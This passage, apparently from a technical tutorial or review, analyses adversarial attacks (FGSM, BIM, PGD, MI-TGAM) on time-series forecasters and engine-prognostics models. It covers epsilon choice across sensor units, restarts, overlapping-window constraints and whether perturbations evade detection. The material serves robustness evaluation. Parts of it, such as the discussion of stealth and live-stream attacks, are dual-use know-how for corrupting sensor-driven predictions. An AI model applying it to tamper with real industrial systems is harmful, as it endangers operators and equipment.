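According to the derivation, PGD should be weaker than BIM at ρ = 1 on models whose gradient signs rarely change. Data from Su and colleagues allow a test of this, because they ran FGSM, BIM and PGD on the same models, with ten steps of ε/10 for BIM and PGD. The table gives the increase in mean squared error under white-box attack, averaged over four forecasters.

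| Data | FGSM | BIM | PGD | PGD ÷ FGSM | PGD ÷ BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical transformers (ETT) | 6.1% | 6.3% | 4.6% | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Electricity use | 8.0% | 7.5% | 5.4% | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Road traffic | 3.1% | 3.1% | 1.9% | 0.61 | 0.61 |

In Su and colleagues' results, PGD was a weaker attack than BIM for all 12 combinations of model and dataset, although they describe PGD as stronger and more reliable.

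The ratio should be slightly below 0.75 when the attack increases the error by only a few per cent. If the attack shifts a prediction by s beyond its clean error r, the squared error rises by 2|r|s + s². Reducing s by a quarter multiplies the first term by 0.75 and the second by 0.56, and the first term dominates when the increase is this small.

These attacks also had to use one perturbation for each time step, shared across the overlapping windows. Su and colleagues chose it at random from the perturbations computed for those windows. This weakens FGSM, BIM and PGD, but to first order it weakens all three in the same proportion.

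The results for individual models fit better than the averages. In eight of the twelve cases, the loss of accuracy under PGD was 0.71 to 0.76 times the loss under FGSM. This ratio is not meaningful for SegRNN, a recurrent forecaster, on traffic data, where the model became 0.3% less accurate under FGSM and 0.8% more accurate under PGD. This case also pulls down the traffic average.

The three exceptions have ratios of 0.60, 0.62 and 0.81. They are the only cases in which FGSM and BIM differ by more than 0.1 percentage points, which suggests that gradients changed direction during the attack, contrary to the assumption in the derivation. For FreTS, a forecaster built from fully connected layers, FGSM and BIM gave identical increases on all three datasets, and the ratios are 0.72, 0.73 and 0.75.

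The effect is larger in the earlier traffic test on TimesNet, which did not use shared perturbations. If the attack shifted every forecast by the same fraction of its clean error, the 85.88% increase in squared error under FGSM and BIM would correspond to a shift of 36%. Three quarters of that shift would raise the squared error by 62%, close to the 59.57% increase under PGD.

The transfer results also suggest that PGD was weaker than BIM because its perturbations were smaller. When Su and colleagues applied the perturbations to other models, the average increase under PGD was 0.74 times that under BIM on the transformer data and 0.73 times on the electricity data. Smaller perturbations would weaken the attack on any model. If PGD had instead become stuck at poor local maxima of the surrogate model, there would be no particular reason to expect the same weakening on other models.

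These results are consistent with the derivation but don't prove it, since anything else that made the perturbations about a quarter weaker would give similar ratios. Repeating PGD with α doubled, which raises ρ to 2 without extra computation, would test the derivation directly. If it is right, most of the gap between PGD and BIM should disappear. On turbofan data, Kundu and colleagues found PGD stronger than BIM at ρ = 1, which constant gradient signs can't explain.

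### What restarts can find

Restarts are useful when different starting points lead to different maxima. Take a single reading with ε = 0.1, and suppose that changing it by δ changes the loss by

δ + 20δ² − 300δ³

The slope at the original value is positive, so BIM raises the reading and, with small enough steps, settles near δ = 0.062, where the loss has risen by 0.07. The best change is δ = −0.1, which raises the loss by 0.40. An attack finds it by starting below about −0.018, where the slope is negative. A random start falls in that range 41% of the time, and at least one of five random starts falls in it 93% of the time.

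Restarts seem to help less on real models. In restart tests by Mądry and colleagues, runs on the same image ended at many different maxima, far apart in the ball but with similar losses. In the tutorial's smaller test, on a handwritten-digit classifier trained on PGD examples, forty steps from the original image produced an error rate of 2.86% and forty steps from a random start produced 2.84%, a difference of two images in 10,000. Heinrich and colleagues likewise saw no significant benefit from a random start on wind-power models. These tests don't rule out a benefit on other sensor models, whose loss may be less regular.

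An experimenter can check this by comparing the final losses of several runs on the same window. If ρ is at least 2 and the gradient signs are constant, all runs end at the same corner of the box and their losses agree. If the losses differ widely, there are several maxima and more restarts may help. When ρ is below 2, some of the spread arises because the steps ended before some readings had moved far enough.

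Random starts can also help an attack avoid flat regions of the loss. The tutorial recommends them in adversarial training because a model can learn to have a shallow gradient exactly at its training points while the loss rises steeply nearby. An attack that starts at one of those points then follows a misleading gradient, and starting a short distance away can give it a useful one.

In regression, an output limit can make the gradient exactly zero. Suppose a model caps its predictions at 125 cycles, the network's uncapped value is 127, and the true value is also 125. Small changes to the readings don't change the prediction, so FGSM and BIM leave the window unchanged. A random start helps only if it brings the uncapped value below 125.

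This is less likely on a large window, because the random changes mostly cancel. Under the linear approximation, a random start shifts the network's value by an amount with a standard deviation of ε‖g‖₂/√3, where g is the gradient of that value. With 1,120 equally weighted readings, the standard deviation is 1.7% of the largest shift the attack could produce. If the largest possible shift is 60 cycles, the standard deviation is about 1 cycle, and a random start lowers the value by more than 2 cycles 2.7% of the time. Thirty restarts have a 56% chance of doing so at least once. Attacking the value before the cap is applied avoids the problem in a single run.

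The same arithmetic applies to the two maxima of the squared error. In the earlier example, an engine had 20 cycles left, the model predicted 18, and the larger error lay above the true value. With the same largest shift of 60 cycles, PGD moves upwards only if the random start raises the prediction by more than 2 cycles, past 20. One run therefore has a 2.7% chance of finding the larger error, and 30 restarts have a 56% chance. If the clean error were 5 cycles, even 30 restarts would almost never find it. Attacking the prediction in both directions needs only two runs, whatever the clean error is.

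## Choosing epsilon when sensors have different units and ranges

Epsilon sets the size of the L∞ ball, while restarts, step sizes and loss functions affect how well an attack searches it. Choosing epsilon is fairly simple for images, because every pixel uses the same scale from black to white. Sensors measure different quantities in different units, and most models receive scaled readings, so one epsilon can allow a change of a third of a degree on one sensor and 22 revolutions per minute on another.

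### Converting epsilon to physical units

Let v be a raw reading. The minimum, maximum, mean μ and standard deviation σ describe the same sensor in the training data.

| Convention | What the model receives | Largest change in physical units |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max scaling to 0 to 1 | (v − min) / (max − min) | ε(max − min) |
| Min-max scaling to −1 to 1 | 2(v − min) / (max − min) − 1 | ε(max − min) / 2 |
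| Standardisation | (v − μ) / σ | εσ |
| Relative bound | v | ε times the absolute value of v |

Studies of the turbofan data scale sensor readings in three ways. *Overcoming Adversarial Perturbations in Data-driven Prognostics Through Semantic Structural Context-driven Deep Learning*, by Zhou, Canady and colleagues, scales them to between 0 and 1. *Remaining Useful Life Prediction Using Temporal Deep Degradation Network for Complex Machinery* (2022) scales them to between −1 and 1, and *Grounding Time-Series Foundation Models in Digital Twin Topology for Predictive Maintenance* (2026) standardises them. If a paper gives an epsilon for "normalised data" without naming the scaling method, readers can't tell how far a sensor reading moved.

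The next table converts ε = 0.1 into physical units for four sensors in FD001, the part of C-MAPSS that Kundu and colleagues attacked. NASA's catalogue entry, *CMAPSS Jet Engine Simulated Data*, lists 100 training engines for FD001, all running at sea level. Temperatures are in degrees Rankine (°R), an absolute scale whose degrees are the same size as Fahrenheit degrees, and pressure is in pounds per square inch absolute (psia). The relative bound is 10% of the sensor's mean.

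| Sensor | Minimum | Maximum | σ | Min-max (0 to 1) | Standardised | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pressure compressor outlet temperature (°R) | 641.21 | 644.53 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 64 |
| Low-pressure turbine outlet temperature (°R) | 1,382.25 | 1,441.49 | 9.00 | 5.9 | 0.90 | 141 |
| High-pressure compressor static pressure (psia) | 46.85 | 48.53 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.027 | 4.8 |
| Core speed (rpm) | 9,021.73 | 9,244.59 | 22.1 | 22.3 | 2.2 | 907 |

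The 14 sensors that most studies keep have ranges of 6.3 to 10.2 standard deviations, so the same epsilon allows a change six to ten times as large after min-max scaling as after standardisation. The relative bound doesn't suit these sensors. Ten per cent of the compressor temperature is 64 °R, about 19 times the full range the sensor covered over the lives of 100 engines.

The size of these changes can be judged against sensor noise. Engines wear slowly, so most of the difference between one cycle and the next is noise. Dividing the standard deviation of those differences by √2 estimates the noise in a single reading. The estimates below use only 16 pairs of consecutive cycles from FD001, so each could easily be off by a fifth. The last three columns show the change under min-max scaling as a multiple of this noise.

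| Sensor | Estimated noise | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressor outlet temperature | 0.31 °R | 0.2 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| Turbine outlet temperature | 4.6 °R | 0.3 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Compressor static pressure | 0.11 psia | 0.3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Core speed | 4.3 rpm | 1.0 | 5.2 | 15.7 |

### Stretched ranges and constant sensors

Core speed stands out because a few high readings stretch its range. The middle half of its readings lie within 16 rpm of one another, but the full range is 223 rpm. At ε = 0.1, an attack can therefore move a reading by about 22 rpm, more than the width of that middle half. A single faulty reading can stretch any sensor's range in the same way. If the compressor temperature were once recorded as 700 °R by mistake, its range would grow from 3.3 to 59 °R, and ε = 0.1 would allow a change of 5.9 °R instead of 0.33 °R. Standardisation is less sensitive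 to a single extreme value, but still affected by it.

Changing operating conditions make sensor ranges much wider. *Predictive Multiplicity in Survival Models* (2025) lists the ranges in each part of C-MAPSS. The compressor temperature runs from 641.21 to 644.53 °R in FD001 but from 535.53 to 644.52 °R in FD002, where engines fly under six combinations of altitude, speed and throttle. If each part is min-max scaled as a whole, the same epsilon allows a temperature change about 33 times as large in FD002. *Operating-Condition Normalization in C-MAPSS* (2026) identifies the six conditions by clustering, so sensor readings can be scaled separately for each condition. Converting epsilon to physical units then depends on the operating condition as well as the sensor, and the conversion can change from one cycle to the next within a window.

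Six of the 21 sensors in FD001 are exactly constant, so min-max scaling them would divide by zero. Common software avoids this by treating their range as 1, which turns epsilon into a change in raw units. For example, the burner's fuel-air ratio is always 0.03, so ε = 0.3 would let an attack change it by ten times its value.

The model also has not learned how to respond to such a change. If an input is zero in every training window, its weights receive no gradient and, without a penalty on large weights, keep their random starting values, which an attack can exploit. Zhou and colleagues gave their LSTM all 21 sensors and let PGD change any of them, so some of the damage they report may come from sensors that carry no information. Removing constant sensors before training avoids this problem.

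A seventh sensor, the bypass-duct pressure, is nearly constant. *A comprehensive study on causal discovery between degradation paths* (2026) counts it among the constant sensors of C-MAPSS, but in FD001 it reads 21.60 psia in about 2% of cycles and 21.61 psia in the rest. Min-max scaling turns these two values into 0 and 1. At ε = 0.3 an attack could change the pressure by 0.003 psia, which is less than the 0.01 psia resolution of the data. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Process Framework for Operating Condition Optimization* (2025) drops any sensor whose standard deviation is below 0.01, which removes this one. But that rule depends on the unit, because in pascals the same sensor has a standard deviation of almost 10 and would be kept.

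Rounding matters for other sensors too. FD001 records bleed enthalpy in whole numbers from 388 to 400, so ε = 0.02 allows a change of only 0.24. If the attacked readings passed through the same recording system, rounding would remove that change.

### Relative bounds

A relative bound depends on the scale's zero point. At 20 °C, a 10% bound allows a change of 2 degrees, but the same temperature is 293 K, and 10% of that is about 29 degrees. Min-max scaling and standardisation avoid this problem because changing the unit or the zero point leaves the scaled values unchanged.

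The relative bound that Su and colleagues use makes sense for quantities with a natural zero, such as electricity use or the share of a road that vehicles occupy. It makes less sense for standardised data, where zero is the sensor's mean. If standardised readings follow a normal distribution, a 10% relative bound allows an average change of 0.08 standard deviations. About 8% of readings lie within 0.1 standard deviations of the mean, and the bound limits changes to those readings to less than 0.01 standard deviations. A reading three standard deviations from the mean could move by 0.3, so the bound allows the largest changes to readings that are already unusual.

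Su and colleagues define the limit with the absolute value of the reading, but their printed update multiplies the sign of the gradient by the reading itself, so when the reading is negative, the step lowers the loss instead of raising it. Their software may well handle this correctly, but anyone implementing the formula should use the absolute value.

### Clipping to the range from 0 to 1

Image attacks clip every pixel to its valid range, and the FGSM formula in Zhou and colleagues' study clips sensor readings in the same way. After min-max scaling, however, a sensor's 0 and 1 are only the lowest and highest values in the training data, not real limits as they are for pixels.

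Three things can go wrong:

- A reading of 0.95 can rise by only 0.05, even if ε = 0.1. Readings tend to approach the ends of their range as an engine wears out, so clipping weakens the attack most on engines close to failure.
- A clean test reading can lie outside the training range. If it is 1.2, clipping changes it by 0.2, which is more than ε = 0.1 allows.
- On standardised data, clipping to between 0 and 1 sets every below-average reading to the mean. The model's error would rise sharply even without an attack.

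The instrument's measuring range, suggested earlier for BIM, is a better limit. A study may also have a reason to keep readings within the range seen in training, for example because the system rejects anything outside it. In that case, the limit should apply only to changes the attack makes.

### Hard-disk data on a scale of 0 to 255

Relative to the input range, Krishan and colleagues used smaller epsilons for hard disks (1.2% to 4.3%) than for household power (5% to 25%), even though the raw values were much larger for hard disks (3 to 11) than for household power (0.05 to 0.25).

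They chose the larger epsilons because they considered the hard-disk model "inherently robust" to small ones. Between ε = 0.05 and 0.2, FGSM raised its error by only 0.92% to 3.87%, and BIM by 1.12% to 4.7%. On a scale of 0 to 255, however, these epsilons are 0.02% to 0.08% of the range, and almost any model would look robust to changes that small.

A fairer comparison uses the epsilon, as a percentage of the input range, at which each model's error doubles. The values below are linear interpolations between the results Krishan and colleagues report.

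| Model | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|
| Household power | 8.1% | 6.6% |
| Hard disks | 1.5% | 1.3% |

By this measure, the hard-disk model is about five times as sensitive as the household-power model, so there is no longer evidence that the hard-disk model was unusually robust. The comparison doesn't show which model is more robust, because a model with a small clean error reaches double that error sooner, and a few extreme values may have stretched the hard-disk ranges.

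### Is an epsilon of 0.3 stealthy?

Researchers often use ε = 8/255, or about 0.03, for colour photographs, because people can barely see a change of that size. Kundu and colleagues chose 0.3 for the turbofan data and say this keeps the attack stealthy. Mądry and colleagues had used 0.3 for handwritten digits, where almost every pixel is black or white, so fairly large changes in grey level need not affect a network's output. That reasoning doesn't carry over to engine temperatures, which don't cluster at two extreme values.

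Kundu and colleagues' evidence for stealth is a set of plots of one engine's compressor outlet temperature. They don't name their scaling method, but the plotted values run from 0 to 0.8, which suggests min-max scaling. With an epsilon of 0.3, FGSM changes every reading with a nonzero gradient by exactly 0.3, or three eighths of the plotted range, so the attacked series could keep the original's shape but couldn't stay close to its values.

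An attack is also harder to detect on this sensor than on most, because it has the most noise relative to its range of the four in the tables above. On core speed, by contrast, ε = 0.3 allows a change of 67 rpm, about 16 times the noise.

A simple detector that compares consecutive cycles would catch many of these changes. If FGSM raises one reading and lowers the next, the difference between them shifts by 2ε. At ε = 0.3, the shift is 2.0 °R for the compressor temperature, about 4.6 times the standard deviation of normal differences. For core speed, the shift is 134 rpm, or 22 times the standard deviation. Checking whether readings stay within the sensor's limits is one of the weakest detection methods available, yet Kundu and colleagues argue that the attacks are hard to detect because the readings often stay within those limits.

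They also test epsilons up to 1.3, and the error keeps rising. Above ε = 1, an attack can move every reading by more than its whole range in the training data. At 1.3, it can change core speed by 290 rpm. These results may be evidence of how the model extrapolates, but they have little to do with small perturbations.

Krishan and colleagues also rely on plots, and describe the changes to household power as almost imperceptible at every epsilon up to 0.25. But the plotted series fall below 0, the lowest value in the original data, so a range check would flag those readings.

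### When the true value stops being true

Large epsilons are a problem even if nobody is checking the data for attacks, because the error under attack is calculated by comparing the new prediction with the original true value. This assumes that the perturbed readings still describe an engine in the same condition, which is false if the perturbation is as large as the effect of wear.

As a rough check on FD001, we can compare engine 1 in its first five cycles, with about 189 cycles left on average, and engine 100 in its last five, with about two left. Across the 14 useful sensors, their average readings differ by at most 57% of the sensor's range, and the largest difference is in the ratio of fuel flow to compressor pressure. With ε = 0.3, an attack can move each engine's readings 30% of the range towards the other's, which is enough to close a gap of up to 60%. It can therefore give the new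 engine and the failing engine the same averages on all 14 sensors.

A model given only those averages could not tell the two engines apart, so it would make the same prediction for both and be wrong by more than 90 cycles on at least one. A real model receives longer windows and can use the pattern from cycle to cycle, so it may do better. Still, some of the error at ε = 0.3 is probably due to information that the perturbation destroyed, which even a robust model could not recover. The same calculation gives an upper limit of about 0.28 for a sensible epsilon with this pair, because smaller perturbations cannot make all the averages equal. Pairs of engines with more similar readings would give lower limits.

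### What can justify a bound

The accuracy of the instrument is a natural starting point for choosing epsilon. Suppose two thermometers, one for compressor temperature and one for turbine temperature, are both accurate to ±1 °R. After min-max scaling, 1 °R corresponds to an epsilon of 0.30 for the compressor temperature but only 0.017 for the turbine temperature. An epsilon of 0.3 could therefore be reasonable for one sensor and far too large for another with the same accuracy.

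Sensor noise gives another possible bound on epsilon, since a change smaller than the noise is hard to see in a single reading, though it may be easy to see in an average. Averaging over 80 cycles reduces independent noise by a factor of √80, or about 9, so a constant shift equal to the noise in one reading is about nine times the noise in the average. To recognise the shift, an operator still has to know what the average should have been. Bolemant and Noethen point out in *Turbofan Sensor-FDI-Bench* that engine wear, operating conditions and sensor faults all affect the signal together, which makes it difficult to say where a deviation came from.

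If the system already has alarm thresholds, the attack should keep readings within them. These thresholds usually allow a larger change in one direction than the other, which a single symmetric epsilon can't represent. For example, a temperature 2 degrees below its upper alarm limit and 40 degrees above its lower one can fall much further than it can rise.

A claim that people can't see an attack should be tested with people. An experimenter could show engineers a mixture of clean and attacked recordings, on the plots they normally use, and ask which were attacked. If the engineers do no better than chance, the attack is hard to see. A plot in a paper is much weaker evidence, because the axis scale may hide the change and readers don't know what normal data look like.

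Detectors are easier to test. The experimenter trains one on clean windows, sets its threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate, such as 5%, and measures how many attacked windows it flags. Each epsilon then has a detection rate as well as a prediction error. An attacker who knows about the detector may be able to evade it, so a high detection rate for ordinary PGD doesn't prove that the system is safe. Zhou and colleagues observe that, for many attack methods, stealth is treated as self-evident once the perturbation's size is limited, an assumption that can be tested by measuring detection rates.

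Experimenters who only want to measure how sensitive a model is can report results at any epsilon, as long as they don't call the perturbations realistic or undetectable without evidence.

### A separate budget for each sensor

All of these criteria give different limits for different sensors, so it makes sense to replace the single ε with a budget εⱼ for each sensor j. The attacks need only small changes. With gₜⱼ as the gradient for sensor j at time step t, the FGSM step and its first-order gain become

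δₜⱼ = εⱼ · sign(gₜⱼ)

first-order gain = Σⱼ εⱼ Σₜ |gₜⱼ|

Doubling one sensor's budget doubles that sensor's contribution to the gain and leaves the others unchanged. The second formula also shows which sensors matter most under a given set of budgets, with a single gradient evaluation.

BIM and PGD need a separate step size for each sensor:

αⱼ = ρεⱼ / I

This gives every sensor the same step ratio ρ. If all sensors share one step size, the ratio varies with the budget. With ten steps of 0.01, a sensor with a budget of 0.2 has ρ = 0.5 and can't reach its limit, while one with a budget of 0.02 has ρ = 5. The attack would then understate the effect of the sensors with the largest budgets.

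Software that accepts only one epsilon can still run this attack. Dividing each sensor's readings by its budget turns the uneven box into an ordinary L∞ ball with ε = 1. An extra layer at the front of the model then multiplies the readings by the same budgets to restore their original units. The signs of the gradients don't change, because every budget is positive.

If each sensor's budget equals its estimated noise, the budgets in min-max units are 0.093 for the compressor temperature, 0.077 for the turbine temperature, 0.067 for the static pressure and 0.019 for core speed. A uniform epsilon of 0.093 would give core speed a budget almost five times its estimated noise.

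Epsilon can also be zero for some inputs. Zhou and colleagues let the attack change the sensor readings but not the three operating settings, because they assumed an attacker couldn't alter those settings. Separate epsilons limit each sensor independently, so they still allow physically impossible combinations of readings.

### Reporting the whole curve

Since no epsilon is clearly right, a plot of error against epsilon is more useful than the error at a single value. Zhou and colleagues plot this for an LSTM on FD001 attacked with 50 steps of PGD, using mean absolute error, the average size of the error in cycles.

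| ε | Change in compressor temperature | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 13.4 |
| 0.02 | 0.07 °R | 47.1 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 °R | 59.6 |
| 0.06 | 0.20 °R | 68.4 |
| 0.08 | 0.27 °R | 70.7 |
| 0.10 | 0.33 °R | 73.1 |

More than half of the total increase has occurred by ε = 0.02, where the change in compressor temperature is about a fifth of the noise, so a small, inconspicuous perturbation was enough to cause serious errors in Zhou and colleagues' LSTM. Kundu and colleagues start their sweep at 0.1, where this curve is already almost flat. The models and windows differ, and the constant sensors may have made the LSTM unusually easy to attack, but a sweep should still begin well below 0.1.

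The curve also depends on the direction of the attack. The results above come from maximising squared error. When Zhou and colleagues instead raised the prediction as far as possible, the mean absolute error at ε = 0.1 was slightly higher, at 75.3 cycles. For a second LSTM, trained with added Gaussian noise, the same change increased the error from 100.6 to 127.9 cycles. Maximising squared error therefore fell well short of the largest error possible inside the same ball for that model, as the earlier argument about the two maxima would suggest.

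Each curve needs a second one for random noise of the same size. Without it, readers can't tell whether a model is vulnerable to carefully chosen perturbations or fails whenever its readings are slightly off. Heinrich and colleagues made this comparison for wind power and found that noise barely changed the error. However, robustness to random noise doesn't guarantee robustness to attack. For example, Zhou and colleagues' second LSTM was trained on noisy data, but its error under PGD at ε = 0.02 was 65.4 cycles, compared with 47.1 for the LSTM trained on clean data.

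A random-noise baseline should match the size of the attack's perturbation, not just its epsilon. FGSM moves nearly every reading by the full ε, whereas noise drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε has only about 58% of the Euclidean length. Adding +ε or −ε at random is a fairer match for FGSM. BIM and PGD change some readings by less than ε, so their baseline can be made by randomly flipping the sign of each entry in the attack's perturbation. This keeps the size of every change and removes only the attack's choice of direction. A single random draw may be unusually strong or weak, so the baseline should be an average over several.

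## Constraints from overlapping windows, time order and linked sensors

An L∞ ball of radius epsilon limits how far each reading can move, but not how the changes fit together. Some perturbations inside it couldn't occur in any stream of readings, because they give the same reading different values in two overlapping windows. Others are physically implausible, for example because they make two thermometers on the same pipe disagree. *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026), a survey of 127 papers, scored each paper's realism from 1 to 3 and found an average of 1.7. A score of 1 meant an unconstrained change to the model's input, and 2 meant a simulated attack that respected limits such as sensor bounds or smoothness.

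### One reading in several windows

If a window of T time steps slides along a recording one step at a time, each reading appears in up to T windows. An attack that handles each window separately treats these copies as unrelated inputs.

In this example, window A covers steps 1 to 3 of one sensor's readings and window B covers steps 2 to 4. In both windows, the loss gradient is −0.5 for the oldest reading, −0.2 for the middle one and +0.6 for the newest. A model that extrapolates a trend and already predicts too high could have this gradient, because raising the newest reading steepens the trend and raising the oldest flattens it. The table uses ε = 0.1.

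| Time step | Gradient in A | Gradient in B | FGSM on A | FGSM on B | Sum of gradients | Shared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | – | −0.1 | – | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| 3 | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| 4 | – | +0.6 | – | +0.1 | +0.6 | +0.1 |

At step 3, FGSM raises the reading in window A and lowers the same reading in window B. To first order, these conflicting perturbations raise the total loss by 0.26. A perturbation with one value per time step can raise it by at most 0.22, and picking one of the two values for step 3 at random raises it by 0.18 on average.

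The attack can weaken much more in a long recording, where most readings belong to three windows and their gradients sum to −0.5 − 0.2 + 0.6 = −0.1. The best shared perturbation lowers every reading by 0.1, which raises the loss of each window by only 0.01, compared with 0.13 for separate perturbations. The model looks vulnerable when each window is attacked separately, but it barely responds to any perturbation of this size that a real recording could contain. Real gradients vary more from window to window, so they usually cancel less completely.

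### Summing the gradients

Su and colleagues give each time step t a single perturbation pₜ, which all windows containing that step must share. The attack then maximises the total loss of all windows:

maximise Σₙ L(f(xₙ + δₙ), yₙ), where δₙ = (pₙ, …, pₙ₊T₋₁)

By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to pₜ is the sum of the gradients from every window that contains step t. Each iteration therefore has four operations:

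1. Cut the shared perturbation into windows and add each piece to its original window.
2. Compute the gradient for every window.
3. For each time step, add up the gradients from all the windows that contain it.
4. Move pₜ by one step along the sign of this sum, then clip it.

The full method, MI-TGAM, also uses the momentum of MI-FGSM. Like PGD, it needs one gradient evaluation per window in each iteration. Su and colleagues say their one-step version needs T evaluations per window, but they also treat it as equivalent to a single iteration of the procedure above, which needs only one.

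Overlapping windows share readings, which also changes PGD with restarts. The program has to draw the random start once per time step for the whole recording, rather than separately for each window. The best run may differ between neighbouring windows, so the program has to compare runs by their total loss over the whole recording and keep one complete run.

Su and colleagues compared MI-TGAM with eight attacks that perturb each window separately. They made those attacks consistent by picking one of the conflicting values at random for each time step. The table shows the increase in mean squared error, averaged over the four forecasters, with the strongest of the eight attacks for comparison.

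| Data | White-box, best other attack | White-box, MI-TGAM | Transfer, best other attack | Transfer, MI-TGAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical transformers (ETT) | 6.4% | 10.9% | 4.3% | 6.5% |
| Electricity use | 8.4% | 25.7% | 4.4% | 8.0% |
| Road traffic | 3.1% | 9.5% | 0.6% | 2.1% |

iTransformer accounts for much of MI-TGAM's white-box result on electricity use. The attack raised that model's error by 55.6% and the errors of the other three forecasters by 15% to 24%.

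The comparison also favours MI-TGAM because random selection is a poor way to make an attack consistent. Suppose the gradients for a reading all have the same size, and raising the reading strengthens the attack in 60% of its windows and weakens it in the other 40%. Summing the gradients keeps 60 − 40 = 20% of the unconstrained gain. Random selection gains that 20% only 60% of the time and loses 20% the rest of the time, so on average it keeps 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 4%. FGSM with summed gradients would be a fairer baseline. In a test on one model, MI-TGAM came close to its full strength after one iteration, so most of its advantage there probably comes from summing.

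### What consistency costs

Su and colleagues measured how much the constraint weakens the attack on only one model and dataset, TimesNet on road traffic. FGSM raised the mean squared error by 85.9% with a separate perturbation for each window and by 3.8% with random selection. MI-TGAM raised it by 15.5%. If every forecast shifts by the same fraction of its clean error, these increases correspond to shifts of 36%, 1.9% and 7.5%. MI-TGAM therefore kept about 21% of the unconstrained shift, and random selection kept about 5%. By the argument above, random selection should keep 4%, the square of 21%.

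The constraint also changes which attack looks strongest. Without it, ADJM, which chooses a direction for each window in advance, raised TimesNet's error the most, by 105%. With it, ADJM raised the error by 1.2%, less than a third of FGSM's increase. ADJM leaves some windows unperturbed, so random selection may often have picked a value from one of them.

MI-TGAM's perturbations for TimesNet transferred slightly better than unconstrained FGSM's, although they raised TimesNet's own error far less. They increased the error of the other three models by an average of 0.9%, compared with 0.2% for FGSM. Summing gradients may cancel the parts specific to one window or model, but both increases are too small to be strong evidence of this.

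Some attacks made the forecasts more accurate. Su and colleagues also tested a gradient-free attack based on Bayesian optimisation, which lowered SegRNN's error on traffic by 3.8%. PGD and three other attacks lowered it by 0.7% to 2.4%. Su and colleagues describe MI-TGAM as the only attack that raised the error in every white-box test, but in their results FGSM, BIM and MI-FGSM did so too. For SegRNN on traffic, these three raised it by only 0.3%. When Su and colleagues transferred perturbations to SegRNN on this dataset, every attack, including MI-TGAM, lowered the model's error.

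The Bayesian attack gave SegRNN the same error whichever model supplied the perturbation, so its perturbations apparently weren't tailored to any model and can serve as a rough noise baseline. SegRNN's traffic forecasts evidently improve when its inputs change slightly, and FGSM's 0.3% increase in error is about four percentage points worse than that baseline.

On SegRNN, the error under attack fell as the input grew from 48 to 120 steps, although longer windows should be easier to attack according to the square-root argument for FGSM. Su and colleagues attribute this to the extra context making forecasts more stable. The consistency constraint may also contribute, because up to 120 windows, instead of 48, must share the same perturbed value for each reading. A test without the constraint would separate the two explanations.

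### Readings that have not arrived yet

MI-TGAM needs later data to compute the gradient for a reading. With 96-step inputs and 96-step forecasts, that data extends up to 191 steps past the reading, which is about eight days for hourly readings.

This is acceptable for measuring robustness. A faulty sensor could produce any consistent perturbation by chance, so the worst one is still a meaningful limit. But the result overstates what someone could do by altering readings as they arrive, because they would have to choose each value before the later readings and the true values exist, and couldn't revise it afterwards.

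Ignoring later windows can make an attack counterproductive. In the three-step example, the newest reading always has a gradient of +0.6, so an attack that considers only the current window raises every new reading by 0.1. The loss rises by 0.06 in the first window and by 0.04 in the second. From the third window on, the attack has raised all three readings and the loss falls by 0.01, so the predictions improve slightly.

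*INTARG* attacks a live stream only when the prediction interval is unusually wide. Its width threshold adapts to recent data so that the attack affects less than 10% of time steps. At those steps it uses FGSM, BIM or BIM with momentum.

This procedure decides when to attack without seeing later readings, but it doesn't fully solve the time-order problem. The paper doesn't specify what replaces the unknown true value when computing the loss gradient. Using squared error with the model's own forecast as the label wouldn't work, but choosing beforehand whether to raise or lower the forecast would.

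*INTARG* does not compare its attack with one that knows the true values, so the results don't show how much the missing information weakens the attack. The results also give another reason to doubt the reported advantage of selecting time steps. The table shows RMSE under BIM on household power data.

| ε | Selected time steps | Non-selective attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.280 | 0.129 | 2.17 |
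| 0.10 | 0.289 | 0.203 | 1.42 |
| 0.15 | 0.310 | 0.287 | 1.08 |

Tripling ε raises the RMSE by 0.158 for the non-selective attack but by only 0.030 at the selected time steps. If the perturbation caused most of the error at the selected steps, that error should grow more, unless the attack had already reached its limit at ε = 0.05. Much of the error at those steps was therefore probably present before the attack.

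### When only some sensors can change

Multiplying the gradient by a mask restricts an attack to certain sensors. The mask is 1 for sensors that may change and 0 for the rest, which is the same as giving the excluded sensors a budget of zero. To first order, the fraction of its gain that the attack loses is the excluded sensors' share of the total gradient size. If 14 sensors contribute equally and five may change, the attack keeps 36% of its gain. It can keep far more if the model relies mainly on those five. In Hadji's smart-home test, an attack on five chosen sensors hid nearly as many anomalies as PGD did by changing every sensor.

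In *FEVA-ICS*, Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of changing fewer inputs. Their benchmark covers 14 anomaly detectors for industrial control systems, using data from a water-treatment testbed and a simulated water network. One detector is a random forest, which combines many decision trees and has no useful gradient, so they computed perturbations on a neural network trained to imitate it. FGSM on all inputs lowered the detector's accuracy from 0.98 to 0.61. When FGSM changed only the inputs with the largest gradients, 50 in normal samples and 25 in anomalous ones, accuracy fell only to 0.93. The restricted attack probably changed at most a quarter of the inputs, since a window of four time steps and 51 channels has 204.

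### Physical relations between sensors

Redundant sensors cause the same conflict as overlapping windows. If two thermometers measure the same temperature, a plausible perturbation has to change both readings by the same amount. The first-order gain is then ε|g₁ + g₂| instead of ε(|g₁| + |g₂|). With gradients of 0.5 and −0.4, it falls from 0.9ε to 0.1ε. A model that uses the difference between two redundant sensors may look very fragile under an ordinary L∞ attack but be much more robust to plausible changes.

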